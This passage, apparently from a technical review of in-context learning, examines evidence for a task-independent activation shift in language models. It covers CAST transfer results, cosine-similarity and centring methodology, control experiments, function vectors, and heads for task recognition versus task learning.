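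Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though. The 140 results are not independent, because the seven sources for each target share the same questions and zero-shot run, but the average gain is positive in all 20 combinations of model and target. CAST very probably raises accuracy in this setup, at least if the experimenters kept the validation and test questions apart, though it is harder to tell why.

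CAST's biggest gain was on Financial Phrasebank, where it raised the base Llama model's score from 37.8%, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, to 58.1%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 78.4% without help. The base model could probably tell good financial news from bad but did not reliably answer in the required format, so part of its gain may come from formatting its answers correctly more often.

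### Does the source task matter?

If the gain came from s_a, the task-specific part, it should depend on the source task. But the seven SciQ scores range only from 94.2% to 95.0%, a difference of four questions. A shift from sorting news stories by topic worked as well for science questions as one from spotting duplicate questions. A common part would produce this result, but so would a generic effect, such as making the model more likely to answer in the required format. We can't tell these explanations apart from the accuracy figures alone.

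Shifts from more similar tasks don't always help more. SST2 and Financial Phrasebank are both sentiment tasks, but the shift from SST2 gave 84.0% on Financial Phrasebank, less than the 86.4% from school science questions.

The form of the answer seems to make some difference. Four of the targets are multiple-choice tasks, as are two of the sources, ARC-Easy and Commonsense-QA. On these four targets, the multiple-choice sources raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points over zero-shot, and the other five sources raised it by 3.3 points. Most of this difference comes from MedMCQA, where the gains were 8.3 and 4.9 points. Sources with a different kind of answer therefore produced a gain about 70% as large. The rest could come from a part of the shift that only multiple-choice tasks share, but the difference is small enough that it could also be noise.

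For prompting, by contrast, Chatterjee and colleagues found that in 80% of cases the source task most similar to the target was also the one whose demonstrations helped most. They measured similarity by comparing the model's hidden states for the two tasks' definitions. The model sometimes copies the source task's labels from the demonstrations. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-2 13B answered a question about financial sentiment with a string of part-of-speech tags. An average over 20 examples contains much less of this detail, so CAST may do better than cross-task prompting partly because it leaves out misleading parts of the demonstrations.

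Tang and colleagues give four examples of questions that CAST got right and the other methods got wrong. One asks for the mass of a mixture of 25 grams of salt and 1,000 grams of water. The model chose 1,000 grams with the zero-shot prompt, 975 grams after demonstrations from BoolQ, and 1,025 grams with CAST. In all four cases the zero-shot answer was already a valid letter or label, so CAST changed the choice of answer, not its format. Four hand-picked successes are weak evidence, but they suggest that better formatting doesn't fully explain why CAST helps.

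A model can still switch to a different answer letter without understanding the question any better. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then gave the letters new meanings and applied the same vectors. Averaged over four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors pushed more strongly toward the old letter than toward the old meaning under all five new assignments. The push toward the letter almost disappeared when they took the vector from a point before the answer options, but CAST takes its shift from after them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. If a model mostly fails by answering "entailment" when the right answer is "contradiction", a vector computed from the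 difference between its successes and failures will largely capture the difference between those two labels.

Both sets of vectors come from contrasting one answer with another. CAST instead averages over source examples with various correct answers, which should cancel most of the push toward any one letter. Five of the sources have no lettered options, and their shifts also improved the multiple-choice targets. A more plausible worry is that the model chooses some letters too often without demonstrations and that the shift corrects this bias. Shuffling the order of the options would test for this.

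### Six languages

In the cross-lingual experiment, Tang and colleagues kept the task the same but took a shift from Amazon reviews in one language and applied it to reviews in another. They tested all 30 pairs of six languages. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five source languages.

| Target language | Zero-shot | Best cross-lingual prompting | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.4 | 87.8 | 92.3 |
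| English | 76.0 | 64.5 | 89.0 |
| Spanish | 91.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| French | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| Japanese | 40.6 | 41.0 | 48.1 |
| Chinese | 30.8 | 38.7 | 44.9 |

CAST had the highest score for all 30 pairs, and some of the gains are far too large to be noise. But the zero-shot scores are strange. The model did worse in English than in German, Spanish or French, though it is unlikely to understand English reviews least well of the four. In Chinese it scored 30.8%. Tang and colleagues don't give the number of labels, but a model could hardly reach 95% in French if it had to predict the exact number of stars, so there were probably two or three. With three labels, random guessing would score 33%. A score below that is more likely to come from the model giving answers in a form that the scoring doesn't accept, or avoiding one of the labels, than from misreading the reviews.

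English demonstrations lowered accuracy on French reviews from 89.6% to between 65% and 69%, while an activation shift derived from English raised it to 95.2%. The demonstrations were of the same task, so the drop must have come from their language or labels. CAST avoided this drop, which was a practical advantage over cross-lingual prompting in this experiment.

German was the best source for both Japanese and Chinese. The German shift brought reviews in each language to 53.2%. Shifts from the other four languages, Japanese among them, brought Chinese reviews to between 42.2% and 43.2%, and no shift from a language other than German brought Japanese reviews above 47.6%. German demonstrations in the prompt were also the best for both. Similarity between languages can't explain this. Something about the German data or its labels might, and it would be worth identifying because it may be what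 transfers.

All six languages have plenty of text and labelled data. The researchers simulated scarcity by withholding the target language's reviews from the method, as they did with the target tasks in the main experiment. But the model had seen a great deal of German and Japanese in training. A shift from English might do less for a language the model barely knows, because the model would have less ability in that language for the shift to draw out.

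### Longer answers

Another test used tasks in which the model writes a longer answer. The source was competition mathematics problems (MATH), and the targets were programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 16.7 | 35.3 |
| Best cross-task prompting | 13.9 | 33.0 |
| CAST | 20.6 | 40.5 |

A model can't solve a programming problem just by picking the right label, so if these results hold up, a shift from mathematics helps with code in some other way, perhaps by making the model work more carefully or in a more orderly way. But there is only one source task, and Tang and colleagues report neither the number of test problems nor the model they used. They also don't explain whether CAST adds the vector only at the end of the prompt or again at each token the model writes. This makes no difference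 for a one-letter answer, but for a long program it could mean adding the vector once or hundreds of times.

### The missing comparisons

Tang and colleagues did not run a matched random control, so they can't rule out that any vector of the same length would have helped. Random vectors often do nothing. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors for particular behaviours had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of equal length. Vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. Because all three controls had effects near zero, the steering effect had to depend on the vector's direction. CAST might well pass the same tests, but Shih and colleagues found that a random vector can have a noticeable effect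 in Qwen.

CAST also tested adding the shift at other positions in the prompt (the first token, a random token, or all tokens), and the results make the question more pressing. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

| Source and target | Model | Zero-shot | First | Random | All | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense-QA to ARC-Challenge | base | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
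| Commonsense-QA to ARC-Challenge | instruct | 79.4 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 82.2 |
| ARC-Easy to MedMCQA | base | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy to MedMCQA | instruct | 53.8 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

The last token is clearly the best place to add the vector, as Tang and colleagues conclude. But in three of the four rows, adding it at the first token also raised accuracy, by two to four points, even though the vector was an average of changes at the last token. Each gain is about one or two standard errors, so the gains may be partly noise. If they are real, either the direction of the shift is useful almost anywhere in the prompt, or some of the benefit comes from disturbing the model at all. Adding a random vector at the last token would help decide between these explanations.

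The researchers also give no cosine similarities, which would show directly how similar in direction two tasks' shifts are. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that cosines between tasks predicted where a vector would transfer, although its vectors separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones and so are not activation shifts. A vector from ARC science questions raised accuracy on biology questions by about 20 points in two models, but lowered it by 11 to 27 points in three models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a text. The researchers could have run a similar check on CAST's 35 pairs of tasks. If the pairs with the most similar shifts also showed the largest gains, that would support the idea that the common direction causes the gains. If the gains were unrelated to the cosines, a generic effect would be more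 likely.

Finally, Tang and colleagues never gave the model demonstrations of the target task itself, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of real demonstrations CAST recovers. On MedMCQA, CAST raised accuracy from 53.8% to 59.7%. It would have recovered 95% of the benefit if MedMCQA demonstrations had raised accuracy to 60%, but only 36% if they had raised it to 70%. Chatterjee and colleagues made this comparison for prompting, with older models. LLaMA-2 13B averaged 47.5% on the five target tasks with no demonstration, 61.7% with one from the best source task, and 65.5% with one from the target task.

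Without this ceiling, the results can't test the claim that in-context learning works mainly through the common part. Tang and colleagues also didn't try removing the shift from a few-shot run. They used each source task's shift whole and never averaged the seven shifts to isolate g. They posted the paper on 17 July 2025 and have not revised it since. There appears to be no independent replication or published reply.

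## How to measure whether shifts agree across tasks

The parallel lines in Tang and colleagues' t-SNE plot can't show whether two shifts point the same way, because t-SNE doesn't preserve directions. It converts the distances between hidden states into probabilities that one state is another's neighbour, does the same for points on a page, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Parallel shifts can therefore cross in the plot, and unrelated shifts can look parallel. An experimenter has to compare directions using the full vectors.

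### Cosines before and after removing the mean

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Take three tasks whose shifts, in a model with only three numbers per hidden state, are

a = (4, 1, 0), b = (4, 0, 1), c = (4, −1, −1)

The dot product of a and b is 16 and each has length √17, so their cosine is 16/17, or about 0.94. The cosine of a and c is 15/√(17 × 18), or about 0.86, and the cosine of b and c is the same. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors, g = (4, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The cosine is then 0 for a and b, and about −0.71 for each of the other two pairs.

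The tasks agree almost completely by raw cosine, which compares whole shifts, but not at all by centred cosine, which compares only the task-specific parts of the shifts.

A high raw cosine between hidden states means very little, because hidden states share a large vector whatever the text is about. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's last-token states for 169 demographic groups. The length of their mean was 95% of the average length of the individual vectors, whereas it would be close to zero for randomly oriented vectors. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the cosine between successive snapshots of a population of AI agents fell from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39 after the researchers subtracted the overall mean. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are whole hidden states, so two of them could have a cosine of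 0.9 because of that shared vector alone.

Activation shifts are different. The vector that all hidden states share is present both with and without demonstrations, so the subtraction removes it. Whatever mean the shifts still have is the common part g, and an experimenter who centred them would delete the very thing they were looking for. For the claim that g is large, then, the raw cosine is the right measure. If T shifts are equally long and have an average cosine of c̄, the share of the common part is

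(1 + (T − 1)c̄) / T

In the example c̄ is 0.89, which gives a share of 0.92. As the number of tasks grows, the share approaches c̄ itself.

Extreme values and noise can also distort a raw cosine. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, cite earlier findings that a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate similarity measures while contributing little to behaviour. Noise instead pulls cosines towards zero. A simple check for noise is to compute a task's shift twice, from separate halves of its queries. If the two shifts have a cosine of only 0.8, then a cosine of 0.7 between different tasks is close to the highest observable value.

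Centring is also flawed, because centred vectors sum to zero and so some of their cosines must be negative. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that if K centred vectors are equally long, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. That is −0.5 for three tasks and about −0.17 for seven. (In the example it is −0.47, because the third remainder is longer than the other two.) Abrahao used this average as evidence in an earlier version of the work, then withdrew it. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in a small language model from 0.362 to 0.002. The drop is good evidence that a shared mean had inflated the first figure. But −1/(K − 1) is almost zero when there are many clusters, so the second figure is weak evidence of how the centres are arranged.

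Comparing each uncentred shift with the mean of the other tasks' shifts avoids the problem. For task a, the mean of b and c is (4, −0.5, 0), and its cosine with a is 0.93. The same comparison gives 0.93 for b and 0.87 for c. The calculation does not bias these cosines up or down, and shifts at right angles to each other would score 0, however few tasks there were. This comparison also matters most for transfer, since the mean of the other tasks' shifts is the vector an experimenter would add to a new task. Subtracting that mean from each shift does not solve the problem. For a, it leaves (0, 1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times the old remainder (0, 1, 0). The remainders for b and c grow by the same factor, so all three cosines stay as they were.

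To test whether the task-specific parts of a and b are similar, the mean has to come from a separate set of reference tasks. If that mean were (3, 0, 0), the remainders would be (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1), with cosines of 0.5, 0 and 0. Using a separate mean doesn't force any of the cosines to be negative. The reference set needs to be large, because subtracting the same vector from two shifts makes them more alike. If all the task-specific parts are unrelated and equally long, the cosine with m reference tasks is about 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 with one reference task and 0.09 with ten.

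Centring can improve results, but it can also mislead. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicts similarities between hidden states from a model's word associations, and centring raised the average share of variance explained from 0.503 to 0.587. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the correlation between the model's similarities and survey results from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of groups, but lowered it among pairs of the same type, the only comparison the researchers needed. The overall improvement came from putting different types of pair on the same scale. The same difficulty arises in brain imaging, where researchers often subtract each small region's average response over all conditions before correlating the conditions with each other. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues discuss this practice in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate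 correlation analyses* (2013).

### Subspaces, similarity matrices and attention heads

An average shift gives each task a single direction, but the changes for individual queries may spread over several. Subspace overlap compares these sets of directions. For each task, the experimenter finds the k main directions of the per-query changes and writes them as perpendicular vectors of length one, u_1 to u_k for one task and v_1 to v_k for the other:

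overlap = (1/k) Σ (u_i · v_j)², summed over all pairs i, j

The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to compare the weights of attention heads.

The overlap expected by chance is k/n, where n is the number of coordinates. Two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3, while two random sets of ten directions in 4,096 dimensions average about 0.002. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 4,096 directions, so even unrelated prompts will easily exceed 0.002. The measure also ignores signs. If demonstrations of one task push hidden states along v and those of another push them along −v, the overlap can be perfect even though each task's shift would undo the other's.

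A similarity matrix contains the cosine for every pair of prompts. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates these entries with the ones a hypothesis predicts, for example 1 wherever two prompts demonstrate the same task and 0 elsewhere. The usual correlation, Spearman's, depends only on the entries' rank order, so adding 0.3 to every cosine would leave the score unchanged. RSA can therefore show which prompts group together, but not how much they all have in common. Someone judging the matrix by eye can see how similar the prompts are overall but may miss the groups. In *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), a matrix of cosines between language tasks was so uniform that unrelated tasks looked alike, while two measures based on probabilities showed clear groups.

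Researchers also compare which attention heads matter for each task. Two random lists of K heads from a model with N heads share K²/N heads on average, which is about 0.4 for lists of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Unrelated lists of that size would most likely share none. Sharing four would be far more than chance, even though four is only a fifth of each list. Even if the two lists were identical, the heads could still output different vectors for the two tasks.

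### Controls for a fair test

High raw cosines between shifts can have several uninteresting explanations, of which chance is the easiest to exclude. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors have cosines of about ±0.016, so almost any real pair will look significantly similar. A stricter control uses random vectors with the same spread as real activations, wide in some directions and narrow in others. In Abrahao's study of how models group words, the separation between clusters looked hundreds of times greater than chance when compared with shuffled groups, but random points with a matching spread came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of it.

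Testing whether a vector has an effect requires matched random vectors as a control. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used this control to compare ways of computing task vectors. Three methods gave vectors that tracked how probable each task was given the prompt, and the random vectors did not.

The next explanation is that any longer prompt would have the same effect. As a control, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, replaced each instruction with a Wikipedia passage of about the same length, to which the model assigned about the same probability. The same control would work for demonstrations.

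Shuffling the labels, as Todd and colleagues did to find their attention heads, breaks only the link between inputs and outputs. When a task has only two possible labels, a random shuffle leaves about half of the examples correctly labeled, so the experimenter has to make sure that the shuffled prompt is uninformative.

These controls fit together. Let h_0, h_text, h_shuf and h_few be the average hidden states under the zero-shot prompt, unrelated text, shuffled demonstrations and real ones. Then

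d_t = (h_text − h_0) + (h_shuf − h_text) + (h_few − h_shuf)

Averaging over tasks splits g in the same way, into the effect of a longer prompt, the added effect of having examples, and the further effect of correct pairs. A large g that came almost entirely from prompt length would have little to do with learning from examples. Measuring only the effect of correct pairs, as Shih and colleagues did, could miss a common part altogether. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about their own controls, noting that an instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, unlike random tokens or Wikipedia text.

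The last control is to vary the prompt format. Li and colleagues found that function vectors, like task vectors, rarely work unless they are taken from the colon just before the answer. If the prompts for every task end in the same colon, their shifts may agree because of what the model does at colons. Experimenters should therefore write some tasks as open questions and others as multiple choice, with different punctuation, and compare tasks both within and across formats.

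### One concept in several formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows how much the format can matter. The paper tests seven concepts, such as antonyms, plurals and the step from cause to effect, in three prompt formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. It uses 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, and runs them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. For each prompt, it computes a function vector from the few heads with the largest average causal effect across all formats.

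In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for prompts of the same type had an average cosine of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven concepts. But two vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

By the formula above, a cosine of 0.90 gives the common part a share of about nine tenths, so an experimenter who used only one type of prompt would report a very large common part. If half of the tasks were open questions and half multiple choice, with cosines near zero between the two halves, the share would drop to a little under one half. Most of what looked common to all tasks would then be shared only by tasks with the same format. A format-specific part could also explain why CAST's multiple-choice sources helped multiple-choice targets somewhat more than its other sources did.

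The researchers checked two simple explanations for the grouping by format. When they changed the multiple-choice answers from letters to words, the function vectors still grouped by format. They also looked at only the three heads that ranked in each format's top ten. These heads' outputs grouped by concept within multiple-choice prompts but were again almost perpendicular between formats, so the same heads functioned differently in different formats.

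For comparison, they also used RSA to pick the heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts with the same concept. The sums of these heads' outputs, which they call concept vectors, had a cosine of 0.55 within a format and grouped mainly by concept. In all four models, the top five heads in this list and the top five causal heads had none in common, as chance would predict. The longer lists overlap more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, compared with about ten by chance.

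One experiment compared the two kinds of vector by giving the 70B model a prompt with three antonym examples, two English-to-French translations, and then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model leaned towards the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. But concept vectors had hardly any effect on zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples to suggest the concept.

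A low cosine did not rule out a causal effect. When the researchers copied the average outputs of single heads from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts with scrambled pairs, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. Copying in the other direction raised it by only 0.02. Later layers may respond to a component of the vector that is too small to raise the cosine much.

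These are sums of head outputs with nothing subtracted, so they include whatever the heads produce at that point in any prompt of the same format. An activation shift might depend less on format, since the zero-shot version of a multiple-choice question also lists the options and ends the same way. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with shifts.

### Instructions and demonstrations

Davidson and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with written descriptions of the task. This comparison is relevant to the common shift because CAST adds its vector to prompts that already contain a description. For each of 50 simple tasks, they had a large model write instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals" and kept the five that worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy was 85.1% with these instructions, 84.6% with ten demonstrations, and 7.7% with the question alone.

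They then extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt, using the 20 most important heads for each. In the best models, an instruction vector raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the two 8-billion-parameter ones. Davidson and colleagues describe these sets as mostly distinct, and most of the heads do differ, but the overlap is more than ten times what chance would give (0.6 and 0.4 heads, respectively).

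Adding the demonstration and instruction vectors together usually worked better than adding only one, which suggests that demonstrations supply something instructions do not. This evidence is weaker because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger shift. A vector built from the heads found with instructions, using their average outputs under demonstrations, mostly worked better than the reverse combination. This hints that the two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms, because with a single mechanism the two combinations should have worked about equally well.

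The partial difference between the internal states that instructions and demonstrations produce is mildly encouraging for the common part. If the states were the same, demonstrations would change little in a prompt that already had an instruction, and there would be no large shift to transfer. But the experiment compares two presentations of the same task, so it doesn't test whether different tasks share a vector. The researchers also acknowledge that it can't prove that no common representation exists, only that function vectors did not reveal one.

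### Subtracting what a head does on ordinary text

Adler and colleagues estimated what each head outputs at a colon in ordinary text and subtracted this background from the function vectors. They based the estimate on a large collection of web text, measuring how strongly each head attends on average from one kind of token to another and what those tokens contribute on average to its output. A head's deviation for a task is its average output on the task's few-shot prompts minus this estimate.

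The experiment covered six tasks on Gemma-2-2B, with 20 pairs for extracting the vectors and 40 for testing, and was repeated with three different splits. It also compared picking ten attention heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues do, with picking ten by the length of the deviation. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent after adding each vector.

| Task | Causal heads, raw output | Causal heads, deviation | Large-deviation heads, raw output | Large-deviation heads, deviation |
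|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country to language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country to currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

Subtracting the background raised average accuracy from 38% to 58% with the causal heads, but lowered it slightly, from 42% to 39%, with the other heads. In GPT-J, all the methods did about equally well.

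The table also shows that two nearly separate sets of heads can carry the same task. In Gemma, the two selections share only two or three of ten heads, but both produce vectors that work very well on the past tense. Low head overlap between two different tasks therefore would not prove that they have no effect in common.

In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, removing the background revealed that the vector encoded the category of the answer. With the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city for all 120 test questions, but almost never the right one. With the raw average, it never named a capital.

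After the average for ordinary text is subtracted, each task's deviation still contains anything that all few-shot prompts share and ordinary text lacks, so the subtraction does not isolate the task-specific part. Any shift common to the tasks would be in that shared component. Adler and colleagues extracted the vectors needed to look for it, and a natural next step would be to compare each task's deviation with the mean of the other five.

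### From no examples to 128

The size and direction of a vector may also depend on how many examples precede the query. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using yes-or-no questions about whether a model would make a given statement. The correct answers were those of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 of these questions with their answers as examples, and added steering vectors of various strengths. To make each vector, they subtracted the average hidden state for answers that contradict the persona from the average for answers that match it.

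A simple equation predicted the results. If p is the probability of the persona's answer, m the steering strength and N the number of examples, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to each model and persona. On steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, predictions and results had a correlation of 0.98. Steering and examples simply add up. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1 and b is −4. The model then needs 16 examples before the persona's answer becomes more likely than not, and if steering contributes 2, it needs only four. The rule breaks down when the steering is very strong, and the answers then drift towards chance.

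In an exploratory experiment, researchers computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The vector became much longer after the first example, then grew slowly in most layers as they added more. Its cosine with the zero-example vector fell suddenly at the first example, while its cosine with the 128-example vector rose gradually. When the researchers rescaled all the vectors to the length of the zero-example vector, those computed with examples steered the model less strongly, though the effect recovered slightly as the number of examples grew. The researchers have no explanation for this.

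If one task's shift comes from one-example prompts and another's from ten-example prompts, the shifts could differ because of the number of examples rather than the task. Experimenters should therefore use the same number of examples throughout, or report how the cosines change with it. They should also report the lengths of the shifts separately, because cosines don't depend on length.

Each of these vectors is the difference between a persona's answers and the opposite answers, so anything that examples do equally to both cancels out. The jump at the first example must therefore be in the part specific to the persona, not the common part. The persona-specific part evidently depends on what else is in the prompt, which gives some support to the view that no single fixed vector can replace demonstrations. The additive equation suggests otherwise, at least for yes-or-no answers averaged over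 many prompts, where a fixed vector can have the same effect as a number of examples.

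## What a common shift could be doing

High cosine similarity between the shifts of different tasks would show that demonstrations change the model in a common way, but not what the change does. A useful starting point is older research that splits the benefit of demonstrations into two parts, only one of which could plausibly be the same for every task.

### Recognising a task and learning it

The first clues came from experiments by Min and colleagues (2022) and others, which scrambled the pairing of texts and labels in the demonstrations or replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" (recounted in Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*). Models still reached non-trivial accuracy, so some of the benefit of demonstrations had to come from something other than correct pairs.

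Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned in training. This doesn't require correct labels. In task learning, the model learns a link between inputs and labels that it did not see in training. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on a wide range of classification datasets. Task recognition alone gave fair accuracy, which did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared only as models grew, and it kept improving with more demonstrations.

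*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives an arithmetic example in which the demonstrations use an unnamed operation, written a(?)b, whose answer is always a + b + 1. For 51(?)36, ordinary addition gives 87 and the demonstrated rule gives 88. Without demonstrations, the model responds with a question about what the operation is. As the number of demonstrations grows, it first uses addition, which it learned in training, and eventually learns the new rule. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a known task and to learn a new one compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

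Task learning gives a model rules that are too specific to explain the common shift, since a rule like "add one more" doesn't help it judge film reviews. Task recognition is a more promising explanation, but recognising a sentiment task must also change the model differently from recognising an arithmetic task. The common shift would have to come from something that happens whenever a model recognises a task from examples.

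### Four possible contents

One possibility is the answer format. Without demonstrations, a model may write a whole sentence where the scoring expects a single letter. If R is the share of answers that belong to the allowed set, and C is the accuracy among those answers, then

accuracy = R × C

Suppose R is 60% and C is 80%, which gives an accuracy of 48%. A shift that only corrected the format could raise accuracy to 80% by raising R to 100%, whereas knowledge of the task would raise C. An experimenter can separate the two effects by scoring only the most probable of the allowed answers, which would remove any gain that came only from the format.

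The shift might instead favour a particular set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". This would also raise R, but only on tasks that use those labels, so a shift from film reviews would not help with true-or-false questions. The shift should work about as well when the experimenter shuffles the labels among the demonstrations. A shift that carried knowledge of how to judge a review would stop helping if the labels were shuffled, but would still help somewhat on a related task with different labels.

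A third possibility is that the common shift is a signal to continue the pattern of the examples, which would make the model rely more on whatever examples its prompt contains. Adding the shift to a prompt with no examples should then have little effect, and adding it to a prompt with wrong examples should make the model's answers worse. If the shift instead carried knowledge of the task, it would help when there are no examples and offer some protection against wrong ones.

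Finally, the shift might help the model use information it already has. A model's hidden states may encode whether a review is favourable without this affecting its answer. If so, a simple classifier trained on the zero-shot hidden states should already predict the right answer, and adding the shift should raise C without making the classifier more accurate. If the demonstrations instead supplied information the model lacked, the classifier should become more accurate too.

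### Separate heads for the labels and the answer

Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for attention heads that do the work of recognition and learning. Each label y has a row w_y in the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores. Let a be a head's output at the last token, and Pa the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the rows of all the labels. The two scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

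learning score = average of a · (w_correct − w_wrong), divided by ‖Pa‖

An attention head with a high recognition score pushes strongly within the space of the labels. A head with a high learning score favours the correct label over the others. The main results are for Llama3-8B with eight demonstrations, averaged over seven classification datasets. The researchers removed the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 of the model's 1,024.

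Without the recognition heads, the share of answers in the allowed set (R in the formula above) fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but R fell by only about 10%. The model still mostly chose from the allowed labels, but it was much worse at choosing the correct one. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because removing the heads that push hardest towards the labels should make the labels rarer. But the definitions don't guarantee that removing the learning heads would have little effect on R.

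In a second test, the researchers changed the demonstrations. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that the model could no longer learn which text goes with which label, removing the learning heads had little effect, but removing the recognition heads still severely hurt performance. When they swapped the labels, for example by marking every negative review "positive", removing the learning heads raised accuracy, presumably because the model no longer followed the false rule.

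The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied widely. In three Llama models, removing the recognition heads identified using film reviews reduced accuracy to close to zero on two datasets with "true" and "false" as answers, one of which also includes "maybe". The effect was smaller on some other datasets and in the two Qwen models.

Tasks can share these heads, which Yang, Cho and Inoue call a task-invariant foundation, without sharing a vector. By definition, a recognition head's output has a large component along the labels of the current task. This component lies along "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and along "true" and "false" for the other datasets, so it belongs mostly to the task-specific part s_t. The outputs may also share a component outside the space of the labels, but the recognition score does not measure it.

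The researchers also summed the average outputs of each group of heads into a vector and added it to zero-shot prompts. On classification, the vector from the recognition heads brought accuracy to about the few-shot level, and the vector from the learning heads usually did less. In the Qwen models, which did better without demonstrations, the two were about equal. When the task was writing a positive or negative film review, the vector from the learning heads worked better in most models. Open-ended answers have no short list of labels to recognise, so if CAST's gains on programming problems are real, they must come from something other than a push towards labels.

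### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads are a well-known mechanism that could provide a signal to continue the pattern. When a token appears for the second time, these attention heads attend to what followed it the first time and make the model more likely to repeat it. If "Lime → Green" appears early in a text, an induction head can help the model write "Green" when "Lime →" appears again. The function-vector heads of Todd and colleagues are the attention heads whose average output on correct demonstrations best restores the right answer after shuffled demonstrations.

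Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were correlated, however. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score.

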